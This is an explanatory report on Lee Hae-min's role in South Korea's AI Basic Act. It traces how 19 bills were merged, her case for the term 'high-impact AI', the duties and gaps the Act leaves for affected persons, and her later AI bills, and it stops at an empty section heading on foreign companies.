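# Lee Hae-min's role in South Korea's AI Basic Act

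## Who is Lee Hae-min, and how did 19 bills become one law?

The AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on AI Development and Establishment of Trust, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea was the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to adopt a comprehensive AI law. Much of the Act is meant to build up the AI industry. On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed its main provisions, including a national AI committee, an AI safety research institute, and state support for research, training data and data centres. The ministry also listed provisions on trust, which apply to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and to high-impact AI, meaning AI used in listed fields that may seriously affect life, physical safety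 or basic rights.

No single lawmaker wrote the Act. A parliamentary committee put it together out of 19 bills, and one of the 19 was Lee Hae-min's.

Before entering politics, Lee had a long career at Google as a product manager and was later chief product officer at Opensurvey, a Korean market-research company. In 2024 she entered the National Assembly for the Rebuilding Korea Party, a small opposition party with 12 seats, and sat on the Science and ICT committee, which handled the AI bills. On 30 August 2026 President Lee Jae-myung chose her as his senior secretary for AI future planning at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, according to *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief* (Kim, 2026).

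### How a Korean bill becomes law

The Assembly has one chamber of 300 members, and any ten of them can propose a bill. The press usually attributes the bill to its lead sponsor, the first name on the list. The Speaker sends it to the standing committee for its subject, which normally holds a public hearing if the bill would create a new law. A bill review subcommittee then goes through the text clause by clause and reports to the full committee, which votes. Next, the bill goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whose formal task is to check the wording and the fit with other laws, though its members often argue about substance too. All members then vote in a plenary session. If the bill passes, it becomes law unless the president sends it back within 15 days.

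When several bills cover the same subject, the committee can write its own text, called a committee alternative, instead of choosing one of them. The alternative goes forward in the committee's name, and the original bills lapse. The Assembly's records class the originals as dropped because the alternative reflects them. A bill gets this label whether it supplied half the final text or a single phrase, so being one of the 19 is weak evidence of influence.

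### Her bill

Lee filed her bill on promoting the AI industry and the use of AI on 11 November 2024. It had 16 names on it, including hers. Her party had only 12 members, so at least four of the 16 must have come from other parties.

Shin & Kim (2024), a Seoul law firm, summarised the bill in its weekly bulletin on legislation. Lee and her co-sponsors began their explanatory note by citing the AI rules then being developed in the United States, the EU and China. They then turned to generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which they thought had shown how large and rapid the coming change would be. They concluded that the industry needed support and the country needed suitable regulation, and they wanted one balanced law to provide both.

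The provisions followed that plan:

- Article 1 set the aims: to promote AI technology and industry, and to secure safety and ethics in view of AI's social and economic effects.
- Article 2 held the definitions, among them AI systems, high-impact AI (other Korean drafts had "high-risk") and the affected person. An affected person is someone on whom an AI product or service has a serious effect, whether or not that person uses it.
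- Article 3 laid down basic principles for developing and using AI, and Articles 7 to 14 dealt with how the government makes AI policy and who carries it out.
- Articles 15 to 22 were for promotion. They included regulatory exceptions, which let a company run a product that existing rules would otherwise block.
- Articles 23 to 25 covered ethical principles, and inspection and certification for safety and reliability.
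- Articles 26 to 29 contained measures to protect users and affected persons from high-impact AI.

By number of articles, this bill was mostly about promotion and administration, with 16 articles on those and seven on ethics, certification and protection. The count is crude, since one article with a binding duty can matter more than eight on support programmes. The summary also leaves unclear how much the last four articles would have required of companies. Its Korean word for "measures", *sichaek*, usually refers to government actions.

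Two other AI bills reached the committee in the same week. Chung Dong-young, whose bill has the same date as Lee's, argued almost entirely from competition, pointing out that the United States had taken about 62% of the world's $141.9 billion of AI investment in 2023. Choi Min-hee, who chaired the Science and ICT committee, filed hers on 14 November. She complained that AI policy was scattered across ministries and also wanted ways to make AI reliable. Of the three bill summaries Shin & Kim printed, only Lee's mentions people affected by AI as a group to protect, but hers is also much longer than the other two, which may partly explain the difference.

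### Late, but not last

*AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), the firm Shin & Kim's note on the plenary vote, lists the lead sponsors of all 19 bills. Five bills came from the People Power Party, which then held the presidency, and twelve from the opposition. Members of both camps jointly sponsored the other two. Lee was the only one of the twelve opposition sponsors from outside the Democratic Party, the largest party in the Assembly.

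Most of the other AI bills were introduced before Lee's. On 31 October 2024, four Korean civil-society groups, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대 (2024), published *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, a joint opinion on the 11 AI bills then before the Assembly. Lee's bill was not yet among them. One of the 11, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, was numbered 2200053, making it the 53rd bill of any kind in the new Assembly.

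If 11 bills were pending at the end of October and the committee merged 19, at least eight arrived in November. The next issue of the weekly bulletin from Shin & Kim (2024) has three more AI bills in it, all from the week in which the subcommittee finished its work. Together the two issues give this picture:

| Lead sponsor | Filed (November 2024) | Names on the bill | Subject | Among the 19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
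| Lee Hae-min | 11 | 16 | Promoting the AI industry and the use of AI | Yes |
| Chung Dong-young | 11 | 14 | Promoting the AI industry | Yes |
| Choi Min-hee | 14 | 11 | Fostering the AI industry and building trust | Yes |
| Chung Hee-yong | 18–24 | 16 | Fostering and developing the AI industry | Yes |
| Cho Seung-lae and Lee In-seon | 18–24 | 11 | AI safety and trust | Yes |
| Sung Il-jong | 18–24 | 10 | AI development and its industrial base | No |

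Members introduced six AI bills in two weeks, apparently to get them in before the committee closed the list. Sung seems to have missed the cutoff.

Lee's bill probably came too late to give the Act its overall structure. By 11 November the committee had already held its hearing, and outside groups had been arguing over the main choices since the summer. The bill could still have supplied wording, because the committee was settling its text around then.

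### From the hearing to the plenary

Lawmakers had been working on a basic AI law since December 2022, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* recounts, and the EU's progress with its own AI Act in 2023 gave the effort momentum. There was talk of a deal in May 2024, at the end of the previous Assembly, but lawmakers didn't reach one, and the draft lapsed when the term ended.

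After the new Assembly started again on AI legislation, its Science and ICT committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024 on bills about AI and digital inclusion, where Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun answered questions for the government. On 13 November, two days after Lee filed her bill, the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the AI Basic Act. The bill review subcommittee approved the merged text on 21 November. The text left out the list of prohibited AI that some had wanted and industry had resisted.

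The AI text was not the main dispute that day. In the same sitting, the subcommittee voted to repeal a law on mobile phone subsidies and passed an accompanying amendment. The Asia Business Daily quoted only one objection, from Park Chung-kwon of the People Power Party, and it was about the phone measures.

It is unclear whether Lee sat on this subcommittee, because the newspaper did not list its members. The Assembly's minutes would show whether she did and anything she said about the text during the subcommittee's review. Press accounts of the stages from the hearing to the plenary quote ministers and other lawmakers, but not Lee.

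The full committee approved the alternative on 26 November. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, and Yoo's *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024) both describe the decision as unanimous, but neither specifies how it was made. The committee may have held a roll-call vote, which records each member's choice, or the chair may have asked for objections and, hearing none, declared the bill approved, which leaves no individual record. Korean committees often use the second procedure. Lee was a member of the committee, so unanimity means at least that she did not block the bill if she was present, but it is not evidence that she argued for it.

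The bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December and the Assembly had impeached him on the 14th. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party criticised Article 4, which exempts AI for defence or national security and leaves a presidential decree to define what counts. He said that defining the exemption by decree "means broadly excluding everything", and asked whether it might cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations, which he said had happened during what he called the recent insurrection. He suggested classifying defence AI as high-impact instead. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that this was a basic law and that defence could have its own law.

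Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party had a different complaint, about Article 40, which lets the ministry investigate when it finds or suspects a violation, or when somebody reports one. Park objected that the committee alternative had added this power to the original text, and called that a poor way to legislate. If he was right, at least one article with real force originated in the committee alternative rather than in any of the 19 bills, so none of their sponsors can be credited with it.

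The last dispute was over copyright. Jeong Hyang-mi, who ran the copyright bureau at the culture ministry, wanted the Act to require disclosure of the list of data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called this unacceptable, and also thought it unnecessary because special provisions in other laws take precedence over the Act. Yoo said more bluntly that the acting president, Han Duck-soo, had settled the matter that morning and that Jeong seemed to have gone outside the chain of command. The committee approved the bill the same morning, and the minister promised later legislation on the points it left open.

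The plenary passed the Act on 26 December. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for it, one voted against and three abstained, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. Choi notes the broad support for the Act in the middle of an impeachment in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and a one-year grace period followed.

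The Assembly's electronic system keeps each member's choice in this vote, but the newspaper gave only totals, and Lee's own vote does not appear in the coverage. Some three dozen members were absent, and the totals do not show whether she was one of them.

### "Passed" or "pursued"

Lee has put the Act near the top of her record. She posted a statement on Facebook on 30 August 2026, the day of her appointment, and two Korean news sites quoted it in different words. *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (정, 2026), a column for iNews24, quotes her as saying that as a member of the 22nd Assembly she "passed" bills including the AI Basic Act and the AI data centre act. *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"* (장, 2026), a report for ZDNet Korea, quotes her as saying she had "pursued" that legislation. The iNews24 version is probably closer to what she wrote, because it is fuller and keeps her opening greeting, while ZDNet's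 reads like a condensation. The difference in wording matters a little, because someone can pursue a law without having much to do with its passing.

Even the stronger verb is normal for a legislator to use. Anyone who sponsored one of the merged bills or sat on the committee could truthfully use it. It would be hard to defend as a claim that she got the Act through. The party policy chiefs reached their agreement two days after she filed, and with 260 votes in favour, the outcome didn't depend on any single member.

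Lee's reputation gives her some claim to a leading role. 장 described her as a leading figure in the Assembly's work on AI bills and quoted an industry source who worried about who would replace her when she left. But reporters have described other sponsors in much the same way. The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* was part of a 2026 series on politicians who led AI legislation.

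Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party member from Gwangju, had spoken earlier than either. On 25 November 2024, before the full committee had voted, he announced that the Act contained key provisions of his own bill, as The Asia Business Daily's *Joincheol Jo* reported. He highlighted the designation of a dedicated agency and a legal basis for the administrative and financial support that Gwangju wanted for its AI complex. Readers can look for those provisions in the Act, but neither version of Lee's statement mentions a specific clause.

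## Why did she want the law to say "high-impact" and not "high-risk"?

The press does credit Lee with the Act's central term, "high-impact". On 28 November 2024, two days after the Science and ICT committee approved the merged text, she took questions for more than two hours at a study meeting on the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, published on 2 December, gives her reasons.

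Lee began with the huge number of services that companies can build on AI models. A law can put duties on the people who make a service or use it directly, but this may leave out others it affects. Her example was a celebrity whose voice had been used to train a voice model. The celebrity may have had no part in making the model and may never use it, but Lee thought the law should protect such people.

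Lee said the two terms cover much the same industries, but "there is a philosophical difference", because the law would regulate impact instead of risk and so protect affected persons as well as users. She also pointed to detailed provisions on what counts as high-impact AI and the room left to add things nobody can imagine yet.

The interview came after the committee had voted, so it explains a choice already made and doesn't record what she argued while the text could still change. She had the concern earlier, though, since her bill of 11 November already defined both high-impact AI and the affected person.

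### Where the term came from

The newspaper calls Lee the lawmaker who proposed the term, and the earlier drafts are consistent with that. In an opinion dated 31 October 2024, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대 compared the definitions in 11 bills. Nine used "high-risk-area AI", and the other two, from Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee, used "high-risk AI". Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a long-standing critic of the Act, writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that "high-risk" became "high-impact" while the committee was merging the bills. Lee's bill arrived at about that time.

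This doesn't quite prove she was first, because Shin & Kim's list of sponsors includes three other bills that were not in the October comparison and could have used the term before she did.

The term seems to have originated outside Korea. Park traces it to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that he thinks strongly influenced the Korean legislation. The Canadian bill expired on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean Assembly passed its own law. Lee may well have brought the term into the Korean debate, but in the interview she compared Korea only with Europe and the United States and did not mention Canada.

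### What counts as high-impact AI

Under Article 2, an AI system is high-impact if it meets two conditions. It must be likely to have a major impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to put these at risk. Its use must also fall in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the fields:

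- energy supply, drinking water production, and nuclear materials and facilities
- healthcare systems and medical devices
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
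- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add other fields by presidential decree.

Lee's contrast between risk and impact doesn't fit this definition well, because the definition contains both. CSET's translation omits the words "or pose a risk to", but Park's translation and a comparison of AI laws by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), an American think tank, include them. The comparison describes the EU's test for listed uses as a serious risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the two laws protect nearly the same interests.

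She was right that the fields barely changed. Most of the October bills already covered energy, water, health, nuclear facilities, biometrics, hiring, loans, transport and public services. Pupil assessment seems to be the main addition, and the four civil-society groups had named assessment in education among the gaps. The room for future additions was not new either, since nine of the 11 bills let the government add fields by decree and a tenth left the whole list to a decree.

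### What a company has to do

A company has to check whether an AI product or service is high-impact before launching it (Article 33). If the company is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column for iNews24, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) advises companies to write down their reasons even when they conclude that a product isn't high-impact, because otherwise they can't prove that they checked.

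If the answer is yes, Article 34 requires:

- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- a plan to protect users
- human management and oversight of the system
- documents that show what the company did for safety and trust
- any further measures that the national AI committee decides on

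The company must also tell users in advance that the product runs on high-impact AI (Article 31) and "shall endeavor" to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights (Article 35).

The committee changed the name of the category but kept the duties. The list in Article 34 is very close to one in Jeong Jeom-sik's earlier bill, which the four groups reprinted in their opinion. That list has the same six items, in a slightly different order, as duties for "high-risk-area AI". The groups thought it too vague to have much effect, and couldn't tell whether "user protection" meant protecting the patient or the hospital that buys a diagnostic system.

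The penalties are small. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, explains that the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 34 and order the company to stop or correct it. The ministry can fine the company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, only if the company disobeys the order. It can impose the same fine without first issuing an order if a company fails to give users advance notice.

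The enforcement decree also exempts some products from all or part of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. Park lists digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships.

### What an affected person can demand

The Act defines the people Lee was worried about. In the English version printed by Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal magazine, an affected person is someone whose life, bodily safety or fundamental rights have been "seriously impacted" by an AI product or service. A user is someone who receives the product or service.

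Article 3(2) provides that affected persons should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's results, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The right covers AI in general, not only high-impact systems.

Article 3 is weaker than it sounds because of its place in the Act. It is one of the general provisions, and KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes, translates its title as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities". Companies' duties come later, in Articles 31 to 36. Article 3 is also missing from DLA Piper's lists of breaches that the ministry can investigate or fine. A company that refuses to explain therefore seems to face no direct penalty under the Act, though the person refused might still cite Article 3 in court.

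Park finds that only one of the regulatory provisions proper, the impact assessment in Article 35, protects affected persons. Companies only have to make an effort to carry it out, and they face no fine for skipping it.

The committee had a stronger model in Hwang Hee's bill, one of the 19, which used the term "high-risk" and still gave people rights against companies. These were the rights to an explanation, to object to or refuse a high-risk AI service, to learn that a system was high-risk, and to request related documents. The bill gave them to "users", and the four groups complained that this might still leave out people who never use the service themselves. The EU AI Act also uses the term "high-risk", and it lets people complain to a supervisory authority and gives those affected by a high-risk system's decision a right to an explanation.

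Lee's example of a celebrity's voice used in training is difficult to fit under the Act, which defines an affected person by the effects of a product or service. A celebrity could argue that a service imitating her voice seriously affects her fundamental rights, perhaps her dignity or her control over personal information. If a court agreed, she would be an affected person and could ask for an explanation. If the finished model never produced anything like her voice, a serious effect would be much harder to show.

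A voice model for entertainment would also fall outside the listed fields, so it wouldn't be high-impact AI. The company would have no duty under Article 34 to outline its training data, and the celebrity might never find out that it included her recordings. She would have to rely on other laws, such as copyright or data protection, for consent, payment or removal. The example is a good argument for defining affected persons, but it gives little reason to rename high-risk AI.

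### Two hiring tools

Hiring is a better test because it is one of the listed fields. Suppose a company buys one AI tool that corrects the spelling in applications and another that scores and ranks the applicants.

Both tools pass the first step of the ministry's guideline because they are used in a listed field. The second step, Lee Keun-woo explains, considers the extent, severity and frequency of the harm the system could do to people, what happens when it malfunctions, and how much a human really intervenes. In his comparison, only the ranking tool is likely to count as high-impact AI, because it in effect decides who is rejected, while the spelling corrector only assists a person's judgment.

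The company might reply that a recruiter makes the final decision. Lee Keun-woo doubts that this helps if the recruiter just copies the ranking. A screen with only an approve button could even be evidence that the human review was a formality. Park describes the guideline more narrowly. He lists only "fully automated hiring" as covered and finds that the guideline leaves out most uses where a human takes part in the decision. On his account, even a recruiter who does fairly little might keep the ranking tool out of the high-impact category.

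Suppose the tool does count. Park works through a case in which a startup resells a developer's hiring tool to a company, which uses it on job applicants:

| Party | Under the EU AI Act | Under the AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with full duties | Operator, with duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | Operator, with duties |
| Hiring company | Deployer, with duties | User, to whom the operators owe protection |
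| Applicant | Affected person, to whom providers and deployers owe protection | Affected person, outside most of the duties |

The ministry treats the hiring company as the user because it receives the tool. The developer and the reseller must therefore notify the hiring company that the tool uses AI, although the company presumably knew this when it bought the tool. They must also have a plan to protect the hiring company. The applicant, who may miss out on a job because of the ranking, has no right to advance notice under Article 31. The ministry's guidelines recommend that operators consider affected persons, but Park sees no basis for this in the Act.

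The ministry is partly responsible for this. Lawyers had expected the Act's "AI use business operator" to mean a business like the hiring company here, but the ministry chose a narrower reading so that the duties would not fall on every industry that uses AI. Park thinks the wider reading is easier to defend, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

A wider reading would put duties on the hiring company but wouldn't fully solve the applicant's problem, because Articles 31 and 34 are still written for users. The four groups warned about this in October 2024, when they asked whether someone whose benefits claim is assessed by AI counts as a user. For people like that, the law reflects Lee's purpose mainly in a definition and a general principle.

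### The category in 2026

When the Act took effect in January, the ministry promised to hold back on investigations and fines for at least a year. During that time it investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The Act's duties already apply. The ministry also said that few current uses qualify as high-impact AI, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 and above, which can drive without a person ready to take over.

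The Electronic Times's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reported that companies were still unsure in September about the criteria for high-impact AI, although 212 of the 461 online questions to the ministry's support desk were about transparency. That month the ministry also began revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026).

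Both sides have complained about the regulation of AI that a company uses only in-house. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the rules. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reported that businesses objected to regulating in-house AI the same way as services to outside customers.

At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, worried that such systems might escape the Act. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) describes her example of a bank that screens loans with AI it built itself. Because the bank provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, it could argue that it doesn't "provide" AI and so isn't an operator under the Act. It might then conclude that it has no duty to tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it can hardly challenge the result. Kang said the Act should rule out this reading,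 but she did not say that the bank would be exempt.

She also asked whether the category covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Lee Keun-woo thinks promotion and performance reviews could fall under the existing item, since it lists hiring and loans only as examples. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members would instead amend the law to add AI that significantly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

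Most of these problems would exist under "high-risk" too. The bank's argument depends on the word "provide", and the applicant's weak position comes from the word "user" and the ministry's reading of it. The questions about insurance and promotion concern the limits of a field that was already in the "high-risk" drafts. Even the ministry's test of seriousness, which covers severity, frequency and malfunction, looks much like an ordinary risk assessment.

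A better argument for "impact" than the one Lee gave is that "risk" suggests something might go wrong, whereas a tool that ranks job applicants can work as intended and still keep someone from getting a job. The definition lists impact as a separate ground, so a court could apply it to such a tool without first finding a defect. The gain would probably be small, since the EU covers hiring tools under "high-risk" by listing them.

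The term "high-impact" has also confused people. On 3 December 2024, the day after Lee's interview appeared, 박 reported in MyDaily that the industry found "high-impact AI" unclear and feared that the vagueness would hold back its growth. In August 2026 Lee Keun-woo still thought the term unfamiliar enough to write a column about it. He wrote that newcomers can't tell whether it means dangerous AI, whether it applies only to big companies, or whether it includes AI that a company buys from someone else. The term "high-risk" would have answered only the first question.

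## What did she want the law to ban, label and demand of foreign companies?

Lee publicly defended leaving bans out of the AI Basic Act. The press coverage has no statement from her on the Act's labelling duty or its rules for foreign companies, and neither subject appears in Shin & Kim's summary of her bill.

### The case for a list of bans

The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, and companies that ignore this risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. In their opinion of 31 October 2024, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대 wanted Korea to have such a list too. They gave examples of what the EU's list covers:

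- social credit scoring, which China has partly introduced
- face-recognition databases built from pictures on the internet, like the one run by the American company Clearview AI
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd
- systems that predict crime for the police

The groups asked whether Korea meant to permit such systems by not banning them. They also argued that bans should not be delayed just because AI is new. Waiting would make a ban harder to pass, they said, because companies will resist bans on products they have already built. It could also hurt the industry if companies invest in something the state later prohibits.

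Only one of the 11 bills the groups reviewed, Kwon Chil-seung's, had an article on prohibited AI. They welcomed the article but thought it was badly drafted, because it left the banned uses entirely to a presidential decree while writing broad exceptions into the law. They wanted the law to name each banned use and allow only the exceptions that use needed.

Kwon's bill was among the 19, so the committee had a draft ban in front of it when it wrote its alternative.

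### Lee's reply

Lee responded to civil society's complaint in her interview with the Asia Business Daily. "Regulation must be practical," she said. "You cannot regulate imagination." She described a basic act as a frame flexible enough to expand, and said specific laws could follow in various fields.

The remark about imagination doesn't answer the groups' argument, because their examples were all things that a company or government had already built or begun to use. A stronger practical objection would have been that a ban needs precise wording, which Kwon's bill lacked. But the EU had already written a list, and the committee could have started with one or two clear cases.

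Her other point, that specific laws can follow, was a common answer at the time. The Asia Business Daily reported that the science ministry also gave this answer when the Legislation and Judiciary Committee raised objections in December. It is also a prediction, and two years later there is evidence to check it against.

### Regulation as promotion

Lee told the newspaper that a basic act exists to regulate, but that the main purpose of regulation should be promotion. She compared this to the car industry, which developed under traffic rules such as traffic lights.

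The comparison supports having clear rules, since people are more willing to drive when they know what other drivers will do. But it doesn't work as an argument against bans, because traffic law bans running red lights and drunk driving, and the car industry has done well anyway.

She also wanted a law somewhere between the European and American models. She said Europe had passed many regulatory laws, starting with its data protection regulation, and now worried about why no big technology companies emerged there. The United States, she said, had started with promotion and then added rules because of ethical problems. She thought Korea was about three years behind.

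In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article from a state institute for health and social policy, 양 (2025) finds that the Act combines a European model based on basic rights with an American one based on industry, and gives somewhat more weight to industry. The lawyers and consultants Andrews interviewed for *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* also thought the Act was less strict than the EU's law.

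When the interviewer asked how to promote the industry, Lee said that companies that run data centres, companies that develop models and companies that build services each need different support. She said the most important step was to open up public data in machine-readable form, so that companies could train models on refined, high-quality material. She had proposed a bill on publishing court judgments partly for this reason. She also wanted the government to help large data-centre operators get electricity that meets the RE100 standard, under which a company uses only renewable power.

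Lee had already named public data as one of her goals when she joined the Rebuilding Korea Party in 2024, according to ZDNet Korea's *청와대 AI 정책 맡는 이해민은 누구* (2026).

### The specific laws that followed

Lee introduced several AI bills of her own after the Act passed, and none of them would ban a use of AI.

| Bill | Filed | Last reported status | Does it ban or restrict a use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
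| Legal technology promotion | July 2025 | Introduced | No |
| Public access to the courts' AI | July 2025 | Introduced | No |
| AI data centres | January 2026 | Merged into an Act that takes effect on 10 March 2027 | No |
| "AI basic society" (three bills) | 14 August 2026 | Introduced | No ban, but a levy and employment duties for some companies |

The two bills of July 2025 are about legal services. The Asia Business Daily's *"Let's Boost Legal Services with AI"* describes the first as a basis for state support of companies that use AI to predict the outcome of lawsuits or draft legal documents. The bill includes training, help for startups and more open public data. The second, with the short name "Court AI Disclosure Act", would give the public access to a court system that recommends similar cases when someone enters a case number. The "disclosure" in its name refers to opening up this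 system, not to making courts reveal how they use AI.

Her data-centre bill had the most success. It treated AI data centres as strategic assets for the economy and national security. Lawmakers merged it with other members' bills on the subject, and the Assembly passed the resulting Act in May 2026. A legislative bulletin from the Gyeonggi provincial council, 경기도의회 (2026), lists a bill of almost the same name, dated 8 January, which reached a subcommittee on 24 February. That bill is probably hers, since its explanatory note also begins with competitiveness and security.

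The new Act removes obstacles to building AI data centres. 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차*, reports that companies will be able to apply for their permits together through the science ministry, with time limits on the decisions. Smaller AI data centres outside the Seoul region will not need an assessment of their effect on the power grid. 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*, also mentions special zones for data centres, but not the renewable power that Lee had wanted. After complaints from residents of his Seoul district, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and nine other members have since proposed an extra local-authority permit for large centres, which would restrict where companies build but not what they do with AI.

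Lee's bills on jobs come closest to a restriction. She filed them with Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party about two weeks before her appointment to the presidential office. ZDNet Korea's *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다* (2026) describes the main bill, which would give people a right to retraining, help in finding new work and a minimum standard of living. Companies would have to plan how to retrain or reassign their workers. For employment changes above a size set by decree, they would also have to give notice and consult beforehand.

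Businesses whose AI or automation significantly affects jobs would pay a levy into a support fund. A company could get the levy reduced or waived if it kept its workers, hired new ones or showed that it couldn't afford to pay. The other two bills would amend the laws on state finance and on levies to make the fund possible.

Under these bills, a company could still replace people with AI, but it would have to pay more and, for large changes, consult first. Lee again presented the rules as a way to promote AI, arguing that protecting jobs and people's spending power lets companies keep benefiting from the productivity it brings. She also promised to consult both industry and labour. 이데일리's *이해민 AI수석 “AI 전환서 사람이 탈락하면 안돼”* (2026) reported that on the day of her appointment she said people must not drop out during the AI transition.

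These bills also protect workers affected by AI that they don't use themselves, but not other people in that position. Protecting all such people was her main reason for the term "high-impact". A bill with a very similar name, which is not part of Lee's package, would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions. Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other members proposed it in September 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reported.

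Lee was right that specific laws could follow, but her own did not address the question the civil-society groups had raised, and neither has the Act. KLRI's list of the Act's articles, which covers amendments up to January 2026, includes none on prohibited AI. Lawmakers have added three articles since the Act passed, one on help with the cost of using AI products and two on research institutes.

One later amendment does fit her wish for public data. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported in October that training data built through government projects would have to go to AI Hub, a shared data platform. The amendment also provides for a single place to look up where public and private data is held. This is narrower than Lee's request that public text in general, including court judgments, be machine-readable.

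Any further bans are now less likely to come as separate laws. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee adopted principles that call for ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before drafting new ones, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. Members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee still allows separate laws for defence and national security, because the Act doesn't cover them, and where industry needs them quickly, as with data centres.

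Under the new principles, the government plans to legislate quickly against misuse of AI, but only once a danger to life, physical safety or basic rights becomes real and existing laws can't deal with it. The four groups had wanted bans in place before companies built the systems.

### The labelling duty

The labelling duty began with the science ministry, which planned it as a response to deepfakes (realistic fake sound, images or video). In August 2024 the ministry announced that the AI Basic Act would require watermarks on content made with generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. By the end of October, before Lee filed her bill, six of the 11 bills that the four civil-society groups compared had a labelling duty.

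According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), Article 31 requires companies to notify users in advance about both high-impact and generative AI. Companies must also label generative AI output and deepfakes as artificial.

The labeling duty covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Someone who only uses AI output in their own work counts as a user and doesn't have to label anything. In *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), Shin & Kim give the example of a person who makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Act places duties on OpenAI but not on that person. This leaves a large gap if the aim is to stop deepfakes, because the person who spreads one is often a user of somebody else's tool.

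Enforcement is also weak. A company that leaves the label off its output can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministry order, as with the duties for high-impact AI.

Two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling rules:

- **Simple editing.** Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other members would exempt AI used for routine editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. The exemption would also cover changes that don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* quotes Kim's reason, which is that a uniform duty doesn't fit the way people create things and could stifle legitimate work.
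- **Divided duties.** Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would have developers mark output in a way that machines can read, while companies that build services on their models would add a label that people can recognise.

Kim's bill could exempt more than it seems to if the final text treats all background generation as routine editing. Correcting a photograph's colours rarely misleads anyone, but a generated background can place a person somewhere they have never been, and that picture might then need no label. Ahn's bill is less risky because it keeps both kinds of label and makes clear who is responsible for each.

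In early August, 안 counted nine amendment bills from the previous six weeks. Two were still in their public notice period, and the other seven had gone to the Science and ICT committee. By the end of the month, Lee was on a different committee, the National Policy Committee.

### Foreign companies

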